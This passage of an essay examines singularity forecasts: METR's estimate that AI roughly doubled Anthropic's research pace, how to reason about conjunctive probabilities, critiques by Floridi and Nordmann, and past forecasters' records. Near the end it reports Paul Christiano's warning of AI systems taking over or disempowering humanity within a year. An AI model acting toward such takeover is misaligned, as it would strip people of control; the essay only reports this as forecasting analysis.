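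The speed-up also shrinks, to a factor of 1.4, when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

### What caused the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It attributes perhaps 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI, but calls this estimate subjective and quite uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution, instead of twice.

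The timing of the speed-up supports a large role for AI. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because setting them up took a day or two, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

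Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

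Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely agreed with METR. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he confirmed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason for the redactions is plausible, but it would apply equally if the evidence were weaker than METR thinks.

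The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the reading of the test scores. In Rodriguez's summary, Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs tend to produce a one-off jump. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in one year. If a one-off jump accounts for 5 of those points, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. This matters for forecasting because a faster pace increases the gain in every later year, while a jump increases it in only one.

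Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding about compute, since a company can expand its computing at the same average rate as before and still have one unusually large step fall within the year. The later internal models weaken his objection somewhat, because they make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but readers then have to rely more on evidence they cannot see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

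### Did Anthropic disagree?

Before METR's report, Anthropic had not claimed a twofold speed-up. Its public risk report in August said AI had considerably increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz.

The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, but a measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

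Anthropic's sentence was also only about how much AI speeds up research, whereas METR's factor of two includes speed-up from all causes. If AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.8, so both statements could be true. METR's estimate is also for October and includes models that Anthropic finished after the date covered by Anthropic's risk report.

So the numbers hardly conflict, but METR objected to how Anthropic presented them. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between "less than two" and "about two" mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one, beyond which it planned to strengthen security and monitor its own AI development more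 closely. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it has crossed the threshold. It based this partly on what it expects of its next models.

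### From a doubled pace to a singularity

METR's study led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. But a doubled pace at one company falls far short of technological change too fast for people to control. That would require the trend to continue, gains on tests to carry over to real research, the speed-up to compound, and the effects to reach the wider world.

Some evidence suggests the trend will continue for a while. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, and computing for training and experiments, and saw none that would prevent further progress within 12 months. METR is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Forecasts beyond 12 months would need other evidence.

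It is less clear whether the gains carry over to real research. Nearly all public measurements use tasks with gradable answers, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. But tests can also understate progress. METR notes that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

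There is hardly any direct evidence for compounding. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. That would be hyperbolic growth, but METR measured only one change of pace. If the pace has doubled once and now stays the same, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years at the old pace. If it doubles again each year, they will bring two, four and eight years' worth, or 14 in all. The two cases look the same in the first year, the only one with data. METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen further. A second lasting rise, caused mainly by AI, would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

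Rodriguez also writes that the loop stops only if it hits a bottleneck such as a shortage of computing power, data or ideas. But if returns to research are low, the loop could also fade gradually, with no identifiable moment when something ran out.

Evidence of accelerating effects in the wider world is even weaker. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 in early 2026. The growth rate was rising, as it would on the way to a singularity. But Todd also gives a simpler explanation. Anthropic had been growing 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

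This mixture makes growth in combined revenue accelerate even if neither company's growth does. If one company has revenue of 90 that multiplies by 3.5 each year and another has revenue of 10 that multiplies by 10, their combined revenue multiplies by 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. The combined growth rate can never exceed that of the faster company. Revenue also measures only what customers pay for AI, so it could keep climbing this way for years before total economic output grew any faster.

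## When is a possible future also a likely one?

The faster progress that METR estimated at Anthropic could lead to a singularity. But people use "could" for claims that need very different amounts of evidence, and writers on the singularity often support a weak claim and then draw conclusions from a stronger one.

### What "it could happen" means

Suppose that by 2040 AI systems design their own successors without human help, and each generation takes less time than the last. Someone might make any of these claims about that event:

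| Claim | In a sentence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Free of contradiction | "The description makes sense." | Understanding the words |
| Allowed by physics | "No law of nature prevents it." | The physics of computing and energy |
| Not ruled out | "Nothing we know shows that it won't happen." | A search for disproof that finds none |
| Plausible | "We know a way it could happen, and have some reason to think each step would work." | Evidence about AI's skill at research, the returns to research and the supply of chips |
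| Probable | "It is more likely than not." | An estimate of how likely the steps are together, and how likely the alternatives are |

Many things that physics allows will never be built. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) separates physical possibility, which covers everything that doesn't contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers what people can make. He complains that promises about nanotechnology often treat the two as the same. A bridge across the Atlantic breaks no law of physics, but that isn't evidence that one will open by 2040.

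"Not ruled out" describes our knowledge rather than the world, so it is easier to satisfy when we know less. Someone who hasn't checked whether 8,051 is prime can truthfully say that nothing she knows rules it out. But 8,051 is 83 times 97, so it could never have been prime. Similarly, the less someone knows about AI research, the fewer futures she can rule out. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2016) argued that a self-conscious machine might still arrive because "hasn't happened yet" doesn't mean "won't happen", then appealed to Moore's law and called the conclusion common sense. The first point is true of almost anything, and Moore's law is about chips and doesn't predict consciousness.

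Several incompatible futures can all be plausible, but at most one can be more likely than not. A forecaster might give a 30% chance each to runaway self-improvement by 2040, a burst of progress that ends for lack of chips, and a worldwide ban. She would consider each one plausible but less likely than not.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes people merging with machines after the singularity, and says it is "equally possible" that machines will wipe us out or enslave us. Two outcomes can be equally possible, in the sense that nothing rules out either, even if one is a thousand times more likely. The essay adds that nobody can estimate these chances, because estimates need observed data and some fixed parameters, and the world after a singularity would have nothing in common with ours. Even if that is right, it applies only to what happens after a singularity. Whether one happens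 depends on earlier developments in chips, research and politics, which people can observe.

### Conditions and routes

Suppose a singularity requires that companies keep getting more chips, AI takes over all AI research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the gains extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade, and nobody stops the process. A forecaster gives the first condition an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if all the earlier ones hold. The chance of all five is

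0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

She thinks each condition is likely to be met, yet she should bet two to one against all of them being met. The chance of meeting them all would be 59% if each had a 90% chance, and 17% if each had a 70% chance.

Suppose machine learning, brain simulation and the enhancement of human brains are independent routes to superintelligence, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, even though each is unlikely to succeed on its own.

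Both results change if the conditions or routes depend on one another. The 33% figure is correct only if each 80% assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. If the forecaster judged each condition separately, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if they always failed together, for example because of a war, and 0% if each failed in a different fifth of all cases.

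A shared cause usually puts the answer in between. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, all five conditions are certain to hold, and if it is hard, each has an independent 60% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to 54%. The three routes might also share a cause, such as lasting peace and generous funding. Suppose there is an even chance of having both, and that each route has an independent 60% chance of success if we do and no chance otherwise. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47%.

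| | Independent | With the shared cause | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five conditions, 80% each | 33% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| At least one of three routes, 30% each | 66% | 47% | 30% | 90% |

Treating the steps towards an outcome as independent when they aren't can produce a bad forecast, even in a familiar field. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who has survived four stages probably has strengths that will help him survive the fifth, so the later figures should have been higher. Trump won the nomination, although that alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong.

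Sceptics can also lower the overall probability by splitting an argument into more steps. If someone splits a condition with an 80% chance into two equally likely steps, each step needs a chance of about 89%. Someone who gives every step 80% out of habit will get 33% from five steps and 11% from ten, even though the future in question is the same.

Believers are more likely to lose track of the steps altogether. In his essay on the singularity, Nordmann observes that experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field but have to take claims from other fields on trust. Suppose a conclusion depends on five conditions, and each of five experts gives the condition in their own field an 80% chance and treats the other four as certain. Each expert would then give the conclusion an 80% chance, and their agreement would look like strong support, but multiplying their five estimates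 gives a chance of 33%.

The form of an argument doesn't show how to combine the probabilities of its parts. Chalmers's argument is a chain of premises, but he gives two separate arguments for the first one. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) finds that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, so all three have to occur. But Eden also describes two ways to get there, through artificial intelligence or human enhancement, and either would be enough.

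Most real arguments combine required steps with alternative routes. If three independent routes each require five steps, and each step has an 80% chance of success, each route has a 33% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. If the routes share four of their five steps, that chance is only 41%. Opponents can also list alternatives, because any one of many obstacles might be enough to prevent a singularity. To combine the figures, a forecaster has to judge whether the failure of one step or route would make the failure of another more likely.

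### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often think a detailed description is more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They were then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students at the University of British Columbia, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

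Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the second option as more likely, so the wording explains only part of the effect.

Forecasters make the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The average estimates, calculated to limit the effect of a few high answers, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate,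 but the estimate more than tripled.

The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause. Singularity scenarios can work the same way. The claim "AI systems will outperform AI researchers by 2035" feels more convincing at the end of a story in which a Chinese company steals an American design, a race begins and both governments drop their safety rules. But every future in which the whole story happens is also one in which AI outperforms researchers by 2035, so the story can't be more probable than the claim alone.

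A scenario can still give a forecaster good reason to change her mind. Some analysts in Istanbul may not have thought of Poland, and hearing about it could have shown them that they had underestimated the chance of a suspension of relations. They should then have raised their estimate for the suspension alone to at least the level they gave the longer scenario.

People make this error less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% of another group of students made the same mistake when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. A reader of the scenario about the stolen design could likewise imagine 100 futures, count those in which AI outperforms researchers by 2035, and then count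 how many of those began with a theft.

### Floridi's case for "implausible"

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi says that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". By true AI he means machines with real intelligence, like those in science-fiction films. He mocks believers who fall back on saying that superintelligence could develop. He writes that "I could be sick tomorrow" is a reasonable worry for someone who already feels unwell, but "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" is not, although neither contains a contradiction.

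Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, points out that people in Japan have good reason to say that an earthquake could happen. He thinks nobody has a comparable reason to say that the singularity could. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to see. Being unable to disprove that the teapot exists is no reason to believe that it does.

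Floridi also rejects the argument that superintelligence will come because people once wrongly thought flight was impossible. The same reasoning would support predicting anything thought impossible, including immortality. But he makes the reverse mistake when he lists failed predictions by famous people, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. A few chosen successes or failures don't show whether superintelligence will come.

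Calling a future implausible requires an argument, just as calling it plausible does. Floridi's argument in 2015 was that nobody knew how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. That was a fair reason for doubt, but people can often produce things they don't understand. Farmers bred better animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and engineers train neural networks whose inner workings they largely can't explain.

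A bigger weakness is that Floridi argues about intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only performance. He thinks today's machines have no intelligence at all, and that adding more zeros will always give zero. Yet he expects unintelligent machines to do more and more tasks, including some that people can't. If AI research is one of those tasks, machines he considers unintelligent could run the feedback loop. To rule that out, he would have to show why AI research is different from the tasks he expects them to master.

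Floridi made his doubts partly testable by betting that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, and none did. The contest was based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In 2022 Floridi still cited the Turing test as a sign that AI would remain limited for the foreseeable future. Three years later Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a human and the AI model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. This shows that Floridi expected too little progress in what such programs can do, though it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is intelligent in his sense.

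Floridi also says he would change his verdict if something in computer science made the emergence of ultraintelligence even remotely plausible. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which is evidence of that kind, at least for a period of acceleration. Thorstad is more careful than Floridi about the larger claim of superintelligence, because he says only that the assumptions about growth lack support, not that they are false.

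### Nordmann's missing "if"

Believers sometimes avoid the question of plausibility by saying only what would happen if the singularity occurred. Floridi accepts that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but adds that we would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. A claim about what would follow from an event can be true even if the event never happens.

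Nordmann calls this pattern "if and then". A writer introduces a merely possible development and then describes a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the development seems certain. Nordmann's clearest example starts with the legitimate claim that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, the "if" is gone, and anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is complicit in murder.

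Davidson's estimate of about 60% for a burst of software progress assumes that AI has already automated AI research. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance of such automation by 2035 should put the chance of both the automation and the burst at 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If she forgets the condition, she will use 60%, which is twice as high. If she thought automation had a 5% chance, the same mistake would make her estimate twenty times too high.

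Nordmann contrasts this with the debate about global warming. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" is also a conditional, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether anyone could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. On this view, a conditional is harmless as long as it directs attention to the conditions that would have to hold.

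His objection therefore applies strongly to someone who drafts laws for conscious machines without asking whether anyone will build them. It applies less to people who measure returns to research or the length of tasks that AI can complete, because they are investigating how likely the "if" is.

### How much confidence the evidence allows

According to Fisher and Severini, Bostrom considers both of his conditions for a posthuman future, that trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible, likely but not guaranteed. Two conditions can each be likely even when it is unlikely that both hold. If the first has a 70% chance, and the second has a 70% chance given the first, the chance of both is 49%. A posthuman future would then have at most a 49% chance, because Bostrom presents the conditions as necessary, not sufficient. The first condition also needs an end date, since nobody can confirm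 that a trend will continue indefinitely.

Nordmann also objects to Bostrom's claim that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". He thinks Bostrom is treating uncertainty as if it made both sides equally probable, much as creationists demand equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

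Uncertainty alone doesn't give us a probability. If we gave every option an equal chance because we didn't know which was right, the result would depend on how we divided the options. Human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 if the options were "before 2050" and "not before 2050", but a 25% chance if they were "before 2050", "2050 to 2100", "after 2100" and "never". But Bostrom concluded only that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. For that, the chance had to be too large to ignore, but it didn't have to be as high as 50%.

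Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* that people who believe in the singularity do so on faith rather than reason. They find no rationalist evidence for it, which is roughly an argument from first principles, and no empiricist evidence, which would come from observation. They call these believers fideists and doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously.

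No forecast can be proved in advance, so a lack of proof doesn't make a belief a matter of faith. A meteorologist who gives rain a 70% chance can't prove that it will rain. Holding a belief takes faith only when the belief is stronger than the evidence justifies. If evidence about AI research justifies giving a singularity this century a 20% chance, someone who gives it 99% is relying partly on faith, and so is someone who is certain that it will never happen. Floridi makes a similar point when he describes believers in the singularity ("Singularitarians") and people who insist that computers can never think ("AItheists") as rival churches.

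### Preparing for the unlikely

A small probability can justify a precaution. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a programme costing $1 billion would halve the chance of it happening. The programme is worth the money if the original chance is more than one in 5,000. At 1%, it prevents an average loss of $50 billion, but at one in a million it prevents an average loss of only $5 million.

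A planner who knows only that a disaster is "not ruled out" can't tell whether it is likely. Floridi writes that anyone who thinks it is better to be safe than sorry about every possibility should always carry a wooden stake in case of vampires. Eden warns against a "policy vacuum" if there is "any truth" to concerns about AI, but knowing that the concerns have some truth isn't enough to choose a policy. Assuming that the harm would be unlimited doesn't help either, because someone can always imagine an equally terrible result of the precaution, such as a plague that a delayed AI system would have cured.

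Nordmann and Floridi also object that worrying about remote futures uses up attention that present problems need. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. Floridi points to the 2.2 billion people who lacked safely managed drinking water in 2019. These arguments are about priorities and don't make a singularity any less likely. Their strength depends on how much a precaution costs and whether the people working on it would otherwise have worked on drinking water.

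In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache (2008) replies that banning speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of our most important ethical projects. People would have to wait until a technology existed before asking whether to develop it, and by then changing course might be expensive. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Michelfelder (2011) argues that speculation can also bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

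Neither benefit requires the scenario to be the most likely one. A hospital that rehearses for a power cut at three in the morning may find that nobody on the night shift has the key to the generator room, which is useful to know even if the next power cut comes at noon. A government could likewise use a story about runaway AI to check whether any official has the authority to shut down a data centre. If none does, that gap exists however unlikely the story is.

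## How have singularity forecasts fared so far?

Singularity forecasts that give a date can eventually be checked, and several well-known dates have already passed. Early forecasters mostly expected too much too soon, but in the last few years, people who made precise predictions about AI have more often underestimated progress.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast without refuting it. His argument that such a machine would design better ones didn't depend on the date, so the missed date doesn't affect it.

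Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. He also expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, or by 2023. That forecast is hard to judge, because nobody will know which means were sufficient until someone succeeds.

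Kurzweil made far more predictions than either of them. In 2010 he graded the 147 he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and claimed 86% accuracy.

Outside assessors were much harsher. In 2012 Alex Knapp, a journalist at Forbes, checked twelve of the predictions for 2009 and found one correct, four partly correct and seven wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers judge the book's predictions, and they found far fewer correct than Kurzweil had. When volunteers later judged the predictions for 2019, they rated more than half of them plainly false. Armstrong and two co-authors also used the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident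 and that models do better than expert judgement.

Twelve predictions are too few to give a firm percentage for the other 135, but Kurzweil also graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest machine that year reached about a tenth of that speed, but he argued that Google's computers together counted as one supercomputer.

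His more important predictions are now reaching their target dates. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by around 2020, but in 2025 it still bought at most about a sixth of what he estimated the brain has. He also expected brain scanning to provide effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Companies had impressive AI systems by then, but engineers had trained them largely on text instead of copying the brain, so he was more accurate about the result than about how it would be achieved.

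Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats doesn't settle the bet, because the rules require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours.

### A habit of saying twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and some needed interpretation. For example, one writer predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, so a reader had to work out what would count as one.

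Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular suspicions about AI forecasts. They found no sign that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but they did find that the most common predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, several people, including Good and Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

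| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

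People who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made the best-known public predictions by then. Most of the people he surveyed didn't expect human-level AI before 2014. The database appears to count his whole survey as one prediction. Some of the supposed habit may therefore come from people who like announcing dates, not from the field as a whole.

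### Forecasters who expected too little

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite error, expecting too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about eighteen months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low.

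The table adds a result from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly questions a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
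| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 to 3.5 hours (FRI panel) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The panel's forecast of time horizons went out of date even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published the 3.1-hour result while the panel was still answering.

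Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it formally.

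Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. If progress multiplies the score, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

One trend that continues longer than expected can make several forecasts wrong at once, so the entries on Todd's list are not all separate surprises. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

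Todd thinks company heads were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Only one of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September came true, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses include a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

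Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general success rate, but much of the disagreement about them comes from the grading method. Amodei's prediction failed if graded on its deadline. If graded on the delay, it was off by months, at least at his own company, Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code by May 2026.

The most detailed forecast of this period is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%, and he considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. It even underestimated AI revenue, giving the largest AI company a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was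 about $65 billion. But the AI Futures Project is grading its own forecast, as Kurzweil did, and most of the scenario's extraordinary events come later.

### Putting a number on a miss

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from the result. For one yes-or-no question it is

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

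In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predicted, among other things, when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
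|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The experts did only a little better than the superforecasters, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten both. But one question is too little to judge a forecaster by. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to forty unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and if exactly one does, her average score is an excellent 0.024. The problem for the superforecasters is that they keep being surprised about AI in the same direction.

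The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is b but states p, she expects a score of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

This is lowest when p equals b, so she can't improve her expected score by exaggerating or by hedging.

Someone who says that the singularity is inevitable gives it a probability of 1. If he sets no date, his forecast can never be scored as wrong, because the singularity could still happen after any number of uneventful years. He will get a perfect score if it happens and no score until then. To risk being wrong as other forecasters do, he would have to give a probability for each of several dates, such as 30% by 2035 and 60% by 2050.

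A dated forecast can't be graded unless it defines what it predicts. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". The report grades its earlier predictions, and rated last year's ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the new prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade it.

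Anthropic made a more testable forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this partly as intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes the forecast more precise and explains why its author is sceptical. The forecast can be checked soon, though people may still disagree about how to compare a machine with a Nobel laureate.

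### The latest dates

After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

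To reach the date, they made simple extrapolations of recent progress, staff's reported productivity and the share of research that AI does, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their own, more elaborate model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, worries about an even shorter period. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that there was "a pretty severe risk" of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity in the next 6 to 12 months. In three lectures, he put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers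 finally sounds the alarm*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence in a software-only singularity, in which better AI speeds up AI research on a fixed supply of chips. He debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
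|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About a third within a year | No slowdown |
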